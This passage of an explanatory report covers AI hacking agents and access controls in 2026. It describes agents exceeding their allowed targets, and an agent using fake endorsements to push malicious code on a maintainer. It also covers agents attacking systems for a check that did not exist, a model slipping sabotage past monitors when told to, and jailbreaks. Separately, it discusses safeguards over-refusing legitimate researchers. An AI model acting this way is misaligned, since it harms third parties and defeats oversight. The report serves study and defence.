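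The maintainer refused. AISI's security team had meanwhile noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems, and it stopped all the runs within about an hour.

The maintainer's refusal may have prevented less harm than it seems. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that earlier versions of the code could have compromised people who ran it, but that the final version relied on an address inside the simulated network and would not have worked anywhere else. The agent had also wrongly decided that two unrelated developers were part of the exercise. These errors would probably have made its plan fail even with the maintainer's approval. AISI still describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, because only human vigilance prevented success.

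### How persuasive AI is

One refusal is weak evidence of how people in general would respond. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in rating with that of participants who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

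The AI models did better than every group of people:

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for two four-hour sessions in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

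The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. It normally sent about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. In an ordinary conversation the AI made about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 under those limits. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, which were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

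In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. That makes the AI more than three times as effective, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of roughly 15 pence is more reliable.

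The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. On policy, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This is reassuring about elections but less so about attacks, because an attacker needs to get a password or an approval only once.

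### Why the maintainer could refuse

The maintainer had advantages that the participants lacked. The maintainer could read the code, and malicious code remains malicious however well its author argues for it. The participants heard claims about policy from a fast writer and had little chance to check them. They had also agreed to take part in a paid study and stayed for a median of 14 minutes, whereas a maintainer can stop replying. Giving away a few pence is also much easier than approving a stranger's change to a program that other people rely on.

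Another difference is that the agent relied on invented supporters, while the models in the experiments relied mainly on information. The experiments therefore don't show how well fake endorsements work, and a well-argued request might have succeeded where the agent's fake endorsements failed.

An attacker can also try many people. If 95% of maintainers would refuse and each decided independently, the chance that all 50 maintainers an attacker approached would refuse is only 8%. In practice, a maintainer who becomes suspicious can warn the others, and in AISI's case a stranger exposed the malware publicly. The participants in the experiments could not warn each other.

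An AI agent that proposes malicious code may not even need to persuade anyone to accept it. At the software company where developers doubled their output with AI, about a third of the changes had no human reviewer by April 2026.

### What careless help can and can't replace

None of the people in these cases knowingly helped an AI do harm, so the cases don't contradict the premise that nobody would. But that premise offers much less protection than it appears to, because the agents got a good deal of help from people who didn't realise they were contributing to harm. These people worked at some of the organisations that know most about dangerous AI. Ordinary companies are probably more careless, though few of them run hacking agents with the safeguards off.

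People who helped by accident nearly always gave the AI access, and in the tests they also gave it an aim. Nobody accidentally corrected a bad plan or told an agent that it had misunderstood its situation. Such help is hard to give without paying attention, and a person who was paying attention would usually have stopped the agent instead. So an AI acting alone will probably find some of the access it lacks, but it will mostly have to do its own planning and checking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face for the sake of a check that did not exist were still bad at planning and checking. The premise is therefore reasonable while AI judgement is poor, but it offers little protection after that.

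None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The agents stole credentials and some data, and the registry's security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious software after about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm from its agents' actions. The agents had very limited goals, such as a flag or a test score, and had no use for most of what they could reach. A careless mistake can be enough to let an AI break into a company, but serious large-scale harm would take many more steps, and some of them might need skills or physical access that no one would supply through carelessness.

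Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called it "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. Anthropic's cases are less encouraging, because a warning is useful only if somebody notices it. The earliest case was from April, but Anthropic did not find it until late July, and the two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

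## Giving full capabilities only to vetted users

Attackers can make up for an AI's weak skills just as researchers can, and the state-backed hackers did this with Claude in 2025. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can choose who works with it. If it gives the full model only to vetted researchers and gives everyone else a version that refuses dangerous requests, it creates the complementarity asymmetry by policy. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this in 2026, mainly for hacking and biology.

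### One Anthropic model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos.

Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in software, but it won't write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break in. If someone asks for an exploit or a test break-in, Anthropic passes the request to one of its Opus models, which have safeguards of their own. It also passes on requests for research and development in the life sciences. The line between finding a flaw and exploiting it makes some sense, because a defender has to find a flaw to fix it, while an attacker also needs a way to use it. But defenders often want exploits too, to prove that a flaw is serious.

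Anthropic was unsure that it could draw such lines well. In June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. Later that month it released Fable 5, the first public version, with safeguards it had deliberately made too strict.

Security workers who want more apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three levels since October:

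| Level | Who can apply | What it adds | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission | Test break-ins, exploits and attack tools | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | The most severe techniques | 25 |

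An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm needs a credential such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can offer a year-old business registration, two certified testers and either a redacted report or a client's reference. Anthropic decides who gets access and can withdraw it at its sole discretion, but it reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Even at the top level, users may not commit extortion, destroy data on a mass scale or cause physical damage.

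The government has also restricted access to whole models. According to the announcements listed with Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for some US organisations after the government approved.

### The public and restricted versions of Astra

OpenAI made a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level. The public version will review code and fix flaws, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, it will not write even a proof-of-concept exploit, which only shows that a flaw can be exploited. At first, only a small group of "alpha testers" could use the full hacking abilities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name them.

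Other defenders apply through a programme called Daybreak, which has a basic level called Blue and an advanced level called Red. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. Paying for the product does not guarantee approval.

The difference between the levels is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests of earlier models on advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work and available only through Red, complied with 95%.

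In September OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced abilities to Blue users. But at the end of November, Blue reduced Astra's refusals only inside organisations that also had Red approval, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself. Individuals can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher who passes OpenAI's checks will usually still get the same refusals from its strongest models as everyone else.

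### Whether researchers make better partners than attackers

Researchers might be better placed to work with an AI even without such rules. There are probably more of them, they may know more, they can ask each other for help, and they can use laboratories legally. The evidence is stronger for some of these advantages than for others.

Defenders very likely outnumber attackers, though nobody can survey the attackers to confirm it. Selective access gives up part of that advantage. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, the programme through which it first offered Mythos to defenders, it added about 150 organisations, a tiny share of those with software to protect. One way to reach more of them is to share the model's results instead of the model. From August, Anthropic let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest fixes, and it set aside $35 million in credits for open-source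 security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Approved security firms can also run Claude for customers, who receive the finished work but never prompt the model.

The evidence that expertise helps is better, but expertise helps anyone who has it. The FortiGate attacker and the beginners in the biology trial often could not correct the AI's mistakes, while the state-backed hackers could correct enough to continue. Researchers therefore have an advantage over amateurs, but probably little advantage over intelligence services.

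Open collaboration is harder to assess. Secrecy probably slows attackers down, because they can't safely ask for help, but nobody appears to have measured by how much. The effect of secrecy may be small in hacking, because attackers can use openly shared tools without contributing anything, as the state-backed group did.

Lawful access to equipment matters most in laboratory work. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Nearly half of them worked, compared with a usual rate of 10–15%. An attacker with the same model would have needed a private laboratory or a testing company that asked no questions. Hacking needs little more than a computer. The researchers' natural advantages seem strongest in biology and weakest in hacking, so restricted access is needed more in hacking.

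Attackers may also not need to match researchers. One success among many attempts can be enough for them, while defenders have to fix flaws on every system that matters. Attackers can copy published work too. When a company publishes a fix, it shows everyone where the flaw was, and customers who haven't installed the fix are exposed.

OpenAI's tests suggest that AI is making this kind of copying much easier. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. The models might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on that test and Sol scored 5.5%, which suggests that until recently the best models could seldom write a working exploit for a new flaw. Withholding exploits from the public denies attackers a skill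 that would let them quickly take advantage of defenders' work.

### How long the lead can last

A company can check users, refuse requests and close accounts only while it controls the computers that run the model. This is how Anthropic stopped the state-backed hackers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy without an account and retrain it until it stops refusing. Nobody can recall the copies. Once any developer publishes a model as capable as the restricted ones, vetting no longer keeps that level of ability from attackers.

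In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. In July AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If that lag also applied to Astra, which OpenAI released in September, open-weight models would match its hacking abilities between January and April 2027. This is a rough guess, because open-weight models may take longer to repeat a jump as large as Astra's.

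Defenders can't use the whole lag, because they need time to get access and then to act on what they find:

usable lead = lag − time to admit defenders − time to fix and install

If admitting defenders takes one month and fixing the flaws takes two, one month of a four-month lag remains, or four months of a seven-month lag. These delays are invented, but they show why faster vetting can matter as much as a longer lag. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand was making the Red Team reviews take longer.

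Other developers may shorten the lag by *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says that people often do this on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts, and that the copied abilities can then reach the public without adequate safeguards. With Fable 5.1, it blocked one known method, in which a user of a new account could edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's thinking. Fable's refusal to write exploits probably also slows distillation of that skill, because other developers can't collect exploits from it to train on. But Fable still writes code for everyone, and much of hacking may depend on coding skill.

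Restricted abilities also spread quickly to a company's other products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 to the public later in the same month that it released Mythos 5.1. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. It also scored slightly higher on a second hacking test and on protein design. Within weeks, safeguards were the only thing keeping the public from using abilities that had recently been limited to a few vetted users.

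Those safeguards are improving but imperfect. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. In one set of OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% overstates the risk of a single attempt, because the public product has further layers of protection. But an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works or OpenAI closes the account.

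When open models catch up with today's restricted ones, vetted defenders will probably have newer models. In hacking, this lead may still help a lot, because defenders can use the newer models to find and fix flaws before attackers with older ones reach them. This lead will probably help less in biology. If an older model is already good enough to help someone start an outbreak, a vaccine laboratory with a better model can reduce the damage but may not prevent it.

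### Legitimate researchers who are refused

Restrictions also deny AI's help to people with good reasons to want it. Many cyber defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might interrupt even work with no obvious connection to security.

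In June, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This average doesn't show how often the safeguards interrupt the people most affected. If security researchers accounted for 1% of sessions and the safeguards interrupted every one, those sessions would add only one percentage point to the average. Anthropic has since made the safeguards more precise. It expected Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards to interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often per session, and its latest biology safeguards trigger on 85% fewer harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology.

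Fable 5.1 does slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 even on ordinary programming, scoring 55.8% against 60.9% on a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0. The two are the same model, so most of the gap probably comes from tasks that Fable's safeguards sent to a weaker model.

Biologists have lost more, because Fable blocks professional questions about biology and drug development. For that reason, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* kept researchers in biology and chemistry to Opus models when it offered laboratories cheaper access to Claude. Anthropic had only begun to enrol life scientists in its access programme for Mythos, so scientists outside that first group could not ask the model for a protein design, though they could read about the ones it had made. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 also hindered research on AI itself by keeping Kirgis and colleagues from testing how well the model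 works as a researcher.

Selective access also gives AI companies power over the cybersecurity industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organisations. Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to US targets, so defenders elsewhere may face stronger attacks before they get the stronger tools.

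### Insiders and stolen accounts

An identity check when an account is opened can't establish who will be using it six months later, or whether an honest employee will later decide to misuse it. Suppose that 150 organisations each fill the 75 places that Red Team Access allows, and that each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the account or having it stolen. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one among the 11,250 users in a year is about two in three.

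The companies try to lower both risks. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires background checks, devices the organisation controls, and logins that resist phishing (tricking someone into giving up a password). OpenAI decided to require hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts from September. These rules should stop many thieves, but they do less to stop a trusted insider who already has the device and the key.

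Catching an insider depends mostly on monitoring. Anthropic normally keeps data from vetted users so that it can look for misuse, but organisations that are already exempt can stay exempt. Under a new system, business customers will store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. Automatic checks will still run, but the insider's employer would have to recognise what the insider was doing.

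Someone inside the AI company could do more damage by stealing the model's weights. They could then run the model without any of these checks, just as anyone could if the developer had published the weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of Astra's saved copies among the protections the company added.

### An AI that acts on its own

Access rules don't protect against an AI that attacks without being asked, because there is no malicious user to exclude. OpenAI treats this as a separate danger that needs separate safeguards. The agents that broke into real systems during hacking tests in 2026 were working for Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI, all of which would pass any reasonable vetting.

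Vetting may even add to this danger. Approved users get models that refuse fewer requests, and security work often involves giving an agent hacking tools and a network to use them on. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises Daybreak users to run them in isolated environments, away from the open internet, and to review what the agents do. That advice is sound, but users can be wrong about whether a machine is isolated, as Anthropic and Irregular were when they believed their test machines had no internet access.

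Inside the company, OpenAI relies on other measures, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It monitors all of Astra's work with tools and alerts people who can stop it. A new Astra model must also pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. In one test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets in 48% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added to the card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try.
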